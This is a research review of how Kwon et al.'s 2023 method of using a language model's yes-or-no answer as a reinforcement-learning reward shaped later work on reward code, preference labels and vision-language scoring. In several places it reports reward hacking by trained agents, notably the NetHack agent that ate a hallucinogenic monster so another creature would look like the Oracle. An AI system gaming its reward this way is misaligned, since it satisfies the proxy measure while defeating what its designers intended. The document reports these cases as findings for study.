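# How "Reward Design with Language Models" (Kwon et al., 2023) influenced later work on rewards from foundation models

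## The 2023 paper: a language model's yes or no as the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. These numbers come from a reward function, which a person usually writes. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead used a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A user describes the desired behaviour in words. While the agent trains, the LLM reads an account of what the agent did and answers yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. This is called a binary prompted reward because it has two values and the LLM is instructed through text (a prompt), without any change to its weights.

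Minae Kwon, Sang Michael Xie and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University wrote the paper with Kalesha Bullard of DeepMind and published it at ICLR 2023, a major machine-learning conference. Since then, some researchers have had a language model write the reward function as a program. Others have asked it for comparisons or graded scores, or used one language model to judge another. Much of this work appears to descend from the 2023 paper, but whether it does depends on exactly what the paper proposed and what later researchers took from it.

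### Why rewards are hard to write

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, written ⟨S, A, p, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. The function p gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. R assigns a real number, the reward, to a state and an action, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Training searches for a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … on average, so the designer has to express every goal for the agent through R.

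A reward function is sometimes easy to write. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Microsoft researchers, gives Atari games as a common example, since they already have a score. Kwon and colleagues start from a harder case, an agent that negotiates salaries. A working mother fighting for a livable wage may want the agent to be stubborn, while a new hire who hopes for a good relationship with the company may want it to be versatile. There is no obvious formula for versatility in a negotiator.

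A reward that only roughly matches the designer's goal can lead to reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing what the designer intended. For example, an agent that earns a point for each new offer could keep making pointless offers and never close a deal. When success is rare, designers often add rewards for intermediate steps. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* that these extra rewards can also push the agent towards a worse policy.

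The other established route is to learn the reward from labelled examples. This requires a lot of expensive data, and the learning has to be repeated for each new user who wants something different. Kwon and colleagues wanted a way to state an objective that is easier than writing a formula and needs at most a handful of examples.

### From the prompt to the reward

Their prompt has four parts. The first, ρ₁, describes the task. The second, ρ₂, comes from the user, who either gives a few labelled examples of the behaviour or names it in a phrase. Examples suit traits that resist definition, such as versatility; a phrase is enough for a textbook concept. ρ₃ is a text version of the agent's latest episode (one complete run of the task), and a small program, the parser f, writes it. ρ₄ is a question: does the behaviour in ρ₃ satisfy the objective in ρ₂? The language model maps this string to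 another string, its answer, and a second parser, g, maps the answer to 0 or 1. In one line, with + for joining strings:

r = g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄))

The result is a proxy reward. It stands in for the reward the user really has in mind, which nobody can read off directly.

Kwon and colleagues illustrate the loop with DealOrNoDeal, a bargaining task that Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017. Alice, the agent in training, and Bob, a fixed partner, have to divide some books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They negotiate with coarse moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) rather than English sentences.

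The user wants Alice to be versatile. Before training, the user supplies a past negotiation in which Alice asks for a book and a hat, Bob asks for the hat, and Alice repeats her proposal. For scoring, the paper defines a versatile Alice as one who never makes the same proposal twice, so this negotiation is an example of what the user does not want.

In a new negotiation, Alice again opens by asking for a book and a hat. Bob asks for the hat, and this time she switches to a book and a ball. They agree, with 4 points for Alice and 5 for Bob. The parser f writes all this out as lines of text, and the question of whether Alice is a versatile negotiator goes underneath. The model answers yes, because she suggested different proposals. The parser g, which does little more than search for the word "Yes" or "No", returns 1 as the reward, and Alice's 4 points don't affect it. The learning algorithm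 then changes Alice's weights to make such play more likely, and the cycle repeats with another negotiation. If an answer contains neither word, training skips the episode.

In the experiments, each DealOrNoDeal prompt contained three labelled examples, each with a short reason. In the first two examples for "stubborn", Alice ends up with the same bundle (one book, one hat, four balls) and the same 9 points, but the first is labelled yes and the second no. In the first, she makes that proposal twice before Bob gives in, while in the second Bob accepts at once. The model therefore can't distinguish the two cases by the final score and needs the course of the negotiation, which the prompt includes.

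The user writes the prompt once, at the start, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use the resulting reward. Kwon and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fine-tune a language model on large amounts of human judgements and use that model as the reward.

### Three tests with GPT-3

The language model was OpenAI's GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). To evaluate it, Kwon et al. wrote a true reward function for each objective and did not show it to the model. Labelling accuracy is how often the model's reward agrees with the true one during training. Agent accuracy is how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfies the true reward function. The averages over all objectives in each task are below.

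| Task | Labelling, baseline | Labelling, GPT-3 | Agent, baseline | Agent, GPT-3 reward | Agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the first and last rows, the baseline is a small supervised model trained on the same examples that GPT-3 received. In the middle row, it is GPT-3 without the objective in its prompt. The paper's headline improvement of 35% is the average difference, in percentage points, between the agents in the table's fourth and fifth columns. Each setting had only three random seeds, and results varied widely across objectives and seeds.

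In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent was the second player. A purely self-interested player would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse unfair ones, and Kwon and colleagues invented five users who do so. One rejects offers below 30% of the sum, and another rejects offers below 60%. Two reject unfair offers only if they are below a dollar amount, $10 for one and $100 for the other. The fifth rejects anything but an even split.

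With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and the supervised model did about equally well. With only one example, the supervised model lost its accuracy, but GPT-3, which also received a short explanation of the label, did not. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67% on average and the agents' accuracy by 28.8%.

In the prompt printed in the paper, the second player is offered $0.22 out of $10, and the explanation is that the player should reject the offer because it is less than $3. The prompt never states the user's rule outright, but the explanation includes its threshold, since $3 is 30% of the total. The supervised model took only non-text inputs, so it did not have this information. I therefore read the result as GPT-3 applying a rule the user had supplied to new cases, rather than inferring the user's preference from one case. For an interface, the ability to apply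 a supplied rule may be more useful anyway.

The matrix games tested objectives that GPT-3 could be expected to know from its training text, so the prompts held no examples. The authors took four classic two-player games (Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma), listed the four possible outcomes of each with their payoffs, and asked which outcomes satisfied a named concept. The concepts were:

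- total welfare, the largest sum of payoffs;
- equality, the same payoff for both players;
- Rawlsian fairness, the best result for the worse-off player;
- Pareto-optimality, where neither player can gain unless the other loses.

An answer with even one wrong outcome scored zero. GPT-3 scored 0.61, far above the near-random 0.19 it scored without the objective, but still mediocre for a reward signal. The agents did better than their labels, with perfect accuracy on total welfare and equality and 75% on the other two concepts, because they needed to find only one correct outcome. In Chicken, as the prompt describes it, three of the four outcomes give the players a total of 4, and any of the three is correct for total welfare.

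There are two reasons to doubt that these answers reflect much reasoning. Accuracy dropped for most concepts when Kwon et al. shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, and they suspect that GPT-3's training data included the games in their usual form. They had also tuned the wording of the prompt on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games in the test.

DealOrNoDeal is the most demanding of the three tasks, with negotiations of up to 100 steps. The four styles for Alice to learn were versatile, stubborn, competitive (she gets more points than Bob) and push-over (she gets fewer). The trained agents differed in style. Competitive Alices finished 2.92 points ahead of Bob on average, and push-overs finished 2.95 behind. About half of a stubborn Alice's moves in a negotiation were unique, compared with 99% of a versatile Alice's.

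The versatile style also shows a weakness in labelling accuracy as a measure of a reward. The supervised model labelled that style about as accurately as GPT-3, because it answered no 96% of the time and about 70% of the negotiations were negative. But a reward that is almost always 0 gives an agent very little to learn from, and the agents trained on it did much worse. Labelling accuracy also failed to predict agent performance when the much smaller GPT-2 replaced GPT-3. GPT-2's labels were 24% more accurate than the supervised model's, but the agents trained on them were still slightly less accurate. High agreement with the true reward is therefore weak evidence that a reward works until someone has trained an agent on it.

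Agents trained on the language model's reward can outperform agents trained on the true reward. For the competitive style, agents trained on the true reward ended more negotiations in disagreement, which gives both sides zero and counts as failure. Kwon and colleagues attribute such cases to reward hacking or to chance in training.

For the stubborn style, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell most when the explanation in the prompt was changed or removed. Accuracy was 0.97 with the original prompt. It averaged 0.91 with synonyms such as "headstrong" and "froward", 0.93 with other example negotiations, and 0.79 with other explanations or none. The supervised model scored 0.58, and it needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3 across the four styles.

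The experiments above used objectives that Kwon et al. defined themselves. In a pilot study, they let ten people choose a negotiating style from a list or invent their own ("polite" and "ambitious" were among the choices). Each person picked three sample negotiations and labelled them yes or no with a short reason. Kwon et al. trained one agent on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. On a scale from 1 to 5 for fit with the chosen style, the first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56, a significant difference (p < 0.001). The examples clearly steered the agent, but an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline. The pilot did not include an agent trained by another method or one with no particular style.

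### Limits and proposed extensions

The tasks are small and either come as text or convert to it easily, unlike a robot's camera images. Kwon et al. wrote the parser f for each task by hand, and in the matrix games they read GPT-3's varied answers themselves.

The language model was also in the training loop less than the description of the method suggests. Because queries to GPT-3 were a constraint, Kwon et al. collected its answers for the Ultimatum Game and the matrix games in batches, saved them, and trained the agents on them. Only in DealOrNoDeal did the model judge new behaviour as the agent changed. This matters for reward hacking because an agent can search for the model's mistakes only if the model judges its new behaviour. One query per episode is also practical for a few hundred negotiations, but much less so for a robot simulation that runs for millions of steps.

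Measuring accuracy required true rewards that a computer could evaluate, and these turned out to be short. "Alice gets more points than Bob" is a line of code. Even "versatile", which was supposed to be hard to express as a formula, was defined as not repeating proposals. Only the pilot study used objectives that nobody had formalised. The three main experiments show that GPT-3 can recognise behaviour that fits a simple rule, but they leave open whether it would have been easier to have the model write the rule.

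Kwon and colleagues suggested a larger user study and two technical extensions. The first was to use multimodal models, which take images as well as text, such as Flamingo (2022). These could judge states that are hard to put into words. The second was to use rewards that aren't binary. A language model assigns a likelihood to each word it might produce, so a "Yes" at 90% could give a higher reward than a "Yes" at 55%.

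### The paper's standing

Pternea and colleagues call the paper the first study to use LLMs for designing an agent's reward, which is true only in a narrow sense. Their own survey describes earlier work that used language to shape rewards, including a system built on BERT, a language model that predates GPT-3. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used fine-tuned LLMs as rewards. Their paper's new contribution was to have a general-purpose model supply the reward from a prompt alone, for an agent that was not itself a language model.

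Cao and colleagues divide the field differently, into implicit reward models, where the language model supplies the reward value itself, and explicit ones, where it writes a program that computes the value. Their discussion of implicit models begins with the 2023 method, under direct prompting. This division puts the later work on reward code in the other branch, so any influence the paper had on that work has to be established case by case.

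Kwon also released the prompts and training code on GitHub, under the user name minaek (2023). By November 2024, the repository had 202 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 19 copies by other users. These counts show interest among programmers but are weak evidence of influence on research.

The best evidence of influence is a later paper that cites Kwon et al. (2023) and states what it took from the method or why it departed from it. A citation in a long list shows only that the researchers knew of the paper. Using the method as a baseline is stronger evidence, because it shows that they considered the method a serious alternative to their own. A shared author shows that someone on the team knew the method well, but not that the team built on it. Sadigh, for instance, co-wrote both Kwon et al. and *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), which has twenty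 authors. Resemblance alone proves very little, since giving GPT-3 a few examples and a question was already common, and other researchers could have arrived at a yes-or-no reward independently.

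## Rewards written as code

Reward code is a program that computes the reward from the state of the environment. A language model writes the program before training starts, and the program then runs without the model. The binary prompted reward needs the model throughout training, and nobody can see exactly how the model produced a yes or no. A person can read a reward program line by line and change any line that looks wrong.

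The best-documented link between the two forms is Language to Rewards (L2R), a June 2023 paper by Yu and colleagues, including Sadigh. They cite two papers that used a language model directly as the reward, one by Kwon and colleagues and one by Hengyuan Hu and Sadigh. They acknowledge that these methods trained agents to follow a user's intentions, but object that scoring the agent's behaviour throughout training "requires a large number of queries".

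### From a sentence to a weighted sum

L2R controls robots, mostly simulated ones. A user might ask a four-legged robot to stand up on its back feet. GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the motion in plain English, choosing among listed options and supplying numbers. In a second stage, it translates this description into code that sets the parameters of a reward. The reward always has the same form:

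R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each residual rᵢ measures how far the robot is from one target, ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns that distance into a penalty, which is zero at the target, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the penalty counts. For body height h, the residual is h − ψ. If the target is 0.5 metres, the body is at 0.3 metres and the weight is 2, this term contributes −0.4 to the reward. Yu and colleagues wrote the residuals in advance, so the language model only picks terms, targets and weights.

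When GPT-4 skipped the first stage and went straight to writing reward code for opening a drawer, it often rewarded an open drawer but left out any reward for moving the hand to the handle.

L2R uses a controller instead of training a policy. The controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and plans again from the new state. Each plan requires computing the reward for many possible futures, and a language model would be far too slow to evaluate them all. Yu and colleagues therefore had a reason to write rewards as code, regardless of their view of the binary prompted reward.

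L2R's main baseline was Code as Policies (2022), in which a language model writes a program that calls ready-made robot skills. Four people co-wrote both papers, and two of them, Fei Xia and Peng Xu, worked on L2R's method. L2R's list of contributions credits Sadigh with advising and writing. Code as Policies looks like the closer influence, and the team seems to have known the binary prompted reward well and decided against it.

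For each of 17 tasks, GPT-4 produced ten reward programs, and the controller ran each one 50 times. L2R reliably solved 90% of the tasks, while the baseline, which called a fixed set of skills, solved 50%. This is good evidence that generating rewards is more flexible than generating calls to fixed skills. Yu and colleagues did not test a prompted reward, so the results don't show whether reward code beats one.

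### Free-form programs

L2R's fixed list of terms limits what a reward can express. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) dropped the list and had GPT-4 write ordinary Python. The prompt describes the environment as Python classes for the robot and the objects, adds some useful functions, and states the goal in a sentence. The resulting rewards are dense, meaning the agent gets feedback at every step. The better ones are also staged. For example, a program for lifting a cube might reward the approach first, then the grasp, then the lift.

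On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on this code did about as well as agents trained on expert-written rewards, or better. Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings to suit the expert rewards, so any bias in the comparison probably favours those rewards.

Text2Reward does not cite Kwon et al. (2023). It claims an advantage in "inference efficiency" over using a language model as the reward. L2R makes the same objection to that approach, and Text2Reward cites L2R repeatedly. If Kwon et al. influenced Text2Reward at all, the influence probably came through L2R.

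*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) automated the revision of the code as well. The prompt contains the environment's own source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate programs, and each one that runs is used to train a policy. A fitness function, a trusted measure of task success, then scores the policies. The best program goes back into the prompt for GPT-4 to vary, and the search continues for five rounds.

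The prompt for the next round also includes a text summary, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, of how the fitness score and each component of the reward changed during training. A component that hardly changed, for example, may need to be rescaled or removed. When the prompt gave only the fitness scores, the average result on one of the two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards outperformed expert human rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen with Eureka's rewards when training was split into stages. The comparison with human rewards may favour Eureka, because it selected its programs using the same measure that later graded them, while the human rewards were taken unchanged from the benchmarks.

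### Is code easier to interpret?

Ma and colleagues mention Kwon et al. (2023) once, in a list of seven works that use pretrained models to produce rewards. They write that most of these works produce "scalar rewards that lack interpretability" and that are hard to improve along the way.

Every reward function in this setting returns a single number, including the ones Eureka writes, so the word "scalar" is a little misleading. They differ in whether anyone can see how the number was computed. The criticism is fair on that point, because a user of the binary prompted reward can read the prompt but not the rule that GPT-3 applies to a negotiation.

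However, the experiments give only limited evidence that reward code is interpretable to people. In Text2Reward's feedback tests, the person giving feedback saw a video of the robot and a learning curve, but no code. In Eureka, GPT-4 rather than a person receives the breakdown of the reward. On most tasks, Eureka's programs also correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few that correlated negatively still worked much better than the human-written ones. A person could read such a program and still not predict that it would work. Neither team measured whether people can predict an agent's behaviour from its reward code.

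The experiments show that a language model can repair code from a short comment. Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged "ant" that lies down, and the first agent ended upside down. After a comment about which way the torso should face, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the next agent lay down correctly. When the task was to stack one cube on another, two rounds of comments took one version from almost no success to almost complete success. Xie and colleagues gave the comments themselves, so the experiments did not test feedback from ordinary users.

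### Counting the queries

The objection that prompted rewards need too many queries depends heavily on the size of the task. One Eureka run generates 80 programs, in five rounds of 16 candidates, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per environment, for a total of 400 programs. Kwon and colleagues trained each DealOrNoDeal agent once on each of 250 negotiating situations, which takes about 250 queries at one answer per episode. The difference between 80 and 250 is too small to decide between the methods, and Eureka has to train up to 80 policies per run, while the prompted reward trains one.

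Tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill for language models, make the comparison worse for Eureka. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, measured them for several systems:

| System | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|
| Text2Reward, without human feedback | 1,724 |
| L2R | 2,311 |
| CARD (Sun and colleagues' own system) | 14,182 |
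| Eureka | 662,883 |

Eureka makes 96 queries rather than 80 if the first batch is counted separately from the five rounds of refinement. If one question about a negotiation takes 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 250 negotiations take 250,000 tokens, well under half of Eureka's token total.

Robot simulations reverse the result. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), a recent system for generating reward code, gave each candidate program 20 million simulation steps of training on most tasks. With episodes of 1,000 steps, that is 20,000 episodes. A prompted reward would need 20,000 answers to train a single policy, or 20 million tokens at the same guess of 1,000 tokens per answer. It would also give the agent only one number per episode, while a program can give one at every step with very little computation. The same program can then train a second agent without further queries.

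So L2R's objection is right for robotics, which Yu and colleagues studied, but weak for the short negotiations in the original paper. With reward code, training often takes most of the compute. CARD reduces the amount of training by first checking each revised program against runs that succeeded and runs that failed. It computes the average reward per step that the program would have given each run. If the successful runs don't mostly score higher, CARD sends the program back for revision without training on it. With three queries per task, CARD matched or beat expert rewards on 10 of 12 tasks.

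### "Versatile" and "polite"

Kwon and colleagues' definition of a versatile negotiator, one who never repeats a proposal, takes two lines of code:

```
def reward(proposals):
    return 1 if len(set(proposals)) == len(proposals) else 0
```

Here `set` removes duplicates, so the two lengths are equal only if no proposal occurs twice. The program needs no language model during training and makes no labelling errors, because it is the true reward. An Alice who makes one proposal and then accepts whatever Bob offers gets the full reward for versatility, a loophole in the definition that is easier to spot in the code than in a prompt with three example negotiations.

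This definition is hard to arrive at because "versatile" could also mean willing to trade different items, or to switch between firmness and concession. A language model asked to write the code would have to choose one meaning, but the user could see which one it had chosen.

"Polite", a style from the pilot study, is harder to write as code because nobody wrote down a definition. Alice chooses only her type of move, not her words. A program could subtract a point each time she uses "insist", but she would then count as perfectly polite if she gave in immediately, which may not be what the user wanted. If the agents negotiated in English, a program could count "please" and "thank you", but the agent would soon learn to use them everywhere. A language model given the whole conversation can at least distinguish this from politeness.

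A check like CARD's could partly solve this problem. A user could label a few negotiations as polite or not, as in the pilot study, and reject any program that scores the impolite ones higher. Three labels would rule out very few programs, but thirty might be useful.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in L2R, where an instruction such as "walk gracefully" is hard to turn into a reward. They suggest letting users show a video instead. Other goals are hard to write as code because they involve physical states that a short list of variables can't describe, such as the shape of a half-folded cloth.

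### Who measures success?

Eureka's main loop needs a fitness function. For its 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, this function is a test that returns 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it did not. The test is already a correct reward, but an agent that never succeeds by accident learns nothing from it. Eureka's contribution is to find a reward that guides the agent towards passing the test.

Kwon and colleagues' users have no trusted fitness function, so they use the language model's yes or no instead. Someone who had such a function for politeness could train a negotiator on it directly, or give it to Eureka. Eureka's 83% therefore shows that reward code can make a known goal easier to learn, but not that it can replace the prompted reward when the goal itself is unclear.

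Ma and colleagues recognise that a fitness function may be missing or may not match what people want. In a variant of Eureka, a person watches the trained agent and writes the feedback in place of the automatic summary. They used this variant to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people new to the project videos of this agent and of one trained with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the first agent, which ran a bit slower but had a gait that looked safer and more stable.

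This is much closer to the situation of a user who wants a polite negotiator, and it is a fairer comparison than the one in the 2023 pilot study. But it covers a single task, and the 20 raters only compared videos. They did not choose the goal or write the feedback.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to avoid using any human-defined measure. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a description of the robot and the task in plain English. A language model then writes three evaluation programs, which vote on the best reward. They object that the "proxy reward function" in Kwon et al. (2023) still depends on criteria that a person defines. This criticism seems a bit harsh, since LEARN-Opt also needs a person to state the objective.

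They compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks, running each system ten times. For the ant, the score is average forward speed:

| Reward | Best of ten runs | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default reward | – | 7.04 |
| Eureka | 7.82 | 5.55 |
| LEARN-Opt | 8.07 | 5.30 |

On all five tasks, the average run of each system produced a worse reward than the simulator's default. Good results came from running the search ten times and keeping the best reward, which Cardenoso and Caarls identified with measures they had written themselves. A user would therefore still need a fitness function, now at the end of the process, to know which of the ten rewards to keep. The tasks also had obvious measures, such as speed or the angle of a pole, so the experiment provides little evidence about goals like politeness.

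### Feedback from video

Other recent systems use a vision-language model to evaluate the trained agent. In *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model breaks a task into a graph of stages, then writes reward code for the stages that need learning. The vision-language model reviews videos of the trained agent and suggests changes. Across ten household tasks, the average success rate was 74.5%, compared with 42.25% for the original rewards from an earlier automated system. On four other manipulation tasks, it reached about 94%.

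This resembles the original idea in Kwon et al. (2023), since a model again judges behaviour against a goal described in words. But here it does so once per trained policy, and its comments go to another language model, which writes the code, rather than to the agent. Yao and colleagues cite Kwon et al. in a group of five early works and repeat the complaint about frequent queries, but do not credit it for this idea.

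All five works are in Eureka's list of seven. Sun and colleagues cite the same seven and raise both the query-cost and interpretability objections against them as a group. The citation most likely passed from one related-work section to the next. It shows that "Reward Design with Language Models" had become a standard example of the older approach, but it is poor evidence that these teams built on the paper.

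Sadikoglu and colleagues cite the paper in one clause, as an example of turning task descriptions into reward signals. Their system, ROOT, is nonetheless the most relevant to a quality like "polite", because it targets styles of movement. They note that a robot dog told to trot can earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. In ROOT, a video model describes such failures, and a record of all earlier attempts helps the language model decide which program to revise.

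Sadikoglu and colleagues also re-ran Eureka, Text2Reward and L2R with the same modern language model. A panel of video models rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent matched its instruction. ROOT averaged 4.14 over seven tasks, against 3.56 for the strongest alternative. When people compared agents on three of the tasks, they preferred ROOT's 51–63% of the time, a much smaller advantage than one might expect from the ratings.

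The ratings are not fully reliable. One competing agent scored 3.94 for its trot, although its measured accuracy, which combines survival, speed, smoothness and the pattern of footfalls, was 0%. The accuracy measures are also incomplete. For a sideways, crab-like crawl, Text2Reward had the best foot contacts (65% against ROOT's 48%), but the video models rated its crawl 2.72 against ROOT's 4.44.

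Gaits such as a trot or a canter have definitions, and the instructions for them specified which legs should move together. The instruction "Creep forward like a spider" leaves more to judgement. On that task, ROOT's accuracy was 35.5%. LAPP, which uses a language model to compare pairs of behaviours instead of writing reward code, had the best result, 54.4%.

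## Comparisons, graded scores and probabilities instead of yes or no

With a yes-or-no reward, two failed attempts both get 0, even if one of them nearly succeeded. Several teams therefore replaced the yes-or-no reward but still used a model as the evaluator, either a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text. Some asked the model which of two behaviours was better. Others asked it for a score, or measured the probability it gave to "yes".

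### How comparisons become a reward

A preference label records which of two behaviours or observations is better. Training needs a number for each observation, and the usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every observation x a reward r(x) and assumes that the evaluator prefers A to B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

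Equal rewards give 50%, and a wider gap moves the probability towards 0 or 100%.

Suppose a VLM compares images of a drawer. It prefers a half-open drawer to a closed one in three of four comparisons, and a fully open drawer to a half-open one in four of five. The odds are 3 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the rewards have to differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the closed drawer gets 0, the half-open one gets 1.10 and the fully open one gets 2.48. The formula then predicts that the VLM would prefer the fully open drawer to the closed one 12 times out of 13, although it never compared those two.

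In practice, a small neural network computes r from the observation and is trained so that its values of r make the collected labels likely. It can then score new observations without the large model, which avoids much of the heavy querying that Yu and colleagues objected to.

Comparisons lose some information. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can show which of two negotiators is more versatile, but not whether either is versatile enough.

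*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) applied this approach to NetHack, a dungeon game that shows a short text message on about 10–20% of its screens. Llama 2 compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained a reward function on its preferences. An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score directly.

In a harder task, the agent had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. With Motif's reward added to the task's own reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but mostly by reward hacking. It killed and ate a hallucinogenic monster, then waited until another creature looked like the Oracle. With a slightly reworded prompt for Llama 2, the agent went down the dungeon as intended.

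Klissarov and colleagues call the 2023 paper "more closely related to our work" than research on feedback for chatbots. They note that it scores complete episodes, while their method, Motif, compares single events. They also object that such scores can specify a task but can't help an agent explore. They describe their reward training as a standard technique from preference-based reinforcement learning, which already used human comparisons, so the citation doesn't show that they started from the 2023 method.

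### Comparing images

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a VLM compare images because a folded cloth is hard to describe in text or code but easy to photograph. They write that Kwon and colleagues "first demonstrated" that large pretrained models can generate rewards for agents in text-based tasks, and present L2R, Text2Reward and Eureka as work that followed.

This clearly credits the 2023 paper with the general idea. The technical parts came from elsewhere, mainly from PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm for learning from human preferences. One of the authors, Erdem Bıyık, also had a personal link to Sadigh through older work, as they had written several papers together on learning rewards from human comparisons.

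In RL-VLM-F, the agent acts, and the system stores images of the results. It then draws random pairs of images and sends each pair to the VLM with the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The prompt has two stages:

1. The VLM describes both images and any difference between them in terms of the goal.
2. The VLM receives its own description and answers 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if it is unsure or sees no difference.

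The system discards pairs labelled −1, whereas Motif keeps ties and trains the two rewards towards each other. The system then updates the reward network and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience. For the drawer task, the VLM labels 40 pairs after every 4,000 steps. Wang and colleagues also tried asking for the label in a single stage on four tasks, and this produced worse agents on three of them.

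The seven test tasks were all simulated: balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer with a robot arm, pushing a ball into a goal with the arm, sweeping a cube into a hole with the arm, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Gemini Pro made the comparisons for every task except cloth folding, where it did poorly and GPT-4V replaced it.

RL-VLM-F beat every automated baseline on all seven tasks. On all but the cloth task, it also matched or beat agents trained on perfect preference labels from the benchmark's own reward function.

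On the cube-sweeping task, Wang and colleagues' method did better than the perfect labels. They suspect this is because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

The VLM labeled more pairs correctly than incorrectly on every task, and it was generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. This suggests that random pairs are a reasonable choice, since many will differ a lot. But an agent that is nearly finished produces mostly similar images, so the labels are probably least reliable when the last details matter.

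The setup also made the images unusually easy to judge. For the three robot-arm tasks, the team made the robot transparent in the images, started the gripper near the object and moved the camera to show the object clearly. The results therefore show that a VLM can supply a good reward under favourable conditions. Because the policy received exact positions rather than images, they don't show that a robot can learn from camera images alone.

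RL-VLM-F has since become a common baseline. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares it with a method that has a VLM rank three to five images in one request. A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise preferences. RL-VLM-F would need twenty requests to get them, because it makes two requests per pair, one for each stage. *CoRe* (2026) sorts competing methods into similarity scores, reward code and preference feedback, with no separate category for prompted yes-or-no answers.

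### Raw scores and the closed drawer

In one baseline, Wang and colleagues asked the same VLM to score how well a single image met the goal, from 0 to 1. They used the same number of queries as RL-VLM-F and a similar two-stage prompt, then trained a network to predict the scores. Agents trained with this network did worse than those trained with RL-VLM-F on all seven tasks.

On the drawer task, the learned score stayed at 0 even while an expert robot pulled the drawer all the way out. This is probably because the VLM gave most images from early training a 0, so a network that always predicted 0 was nearly always right. Comparing two images avoids this problem, because one bad image can still be better than another.

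In this experiment, Wang and colleagues tested graded scores but not yes-or-no questions like those Kwon and colleagues used. A yes-or-no question could easily have failed on the drawer in the same way, since "no" is the correct answer for almost every early image. But Kwon and colleagues' method judges whole episodes rather than single images.

The size of RL-VLM-F's advantage is also a bit uncertain. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses ratings instead of pairs, reran RL-VLM-F with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rerun reproduced the earlier results for the drawer and the cube, but performed worse on the ball. Two similarity-based baselines did better than Wang and colleagues had reported.

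Some newer models still make large scoring errors. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. Training a VLM specifically to score robot videos helps a little. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.811 for GPT-5, both from 2025.

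### Similarity without a question

Another family of rewards also uses models trained on images and text, but asks them nothing. CLIP, a model from 2021, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a sentence. Training brings the lists of matching images and captions close together. For a task description l and an image o, the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

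r = (F_L(l) · F_I(o)) / (‖F_L(l)‖ ‖F_I(o)‖)

Here F_L is the text network and F_I is the image network. The reward for "The drawer is opened" should rise as the drawer opens. No model produces an answer, so there is no prompt in which a user could explain a judgement, as there was in the Ultimatum Game.

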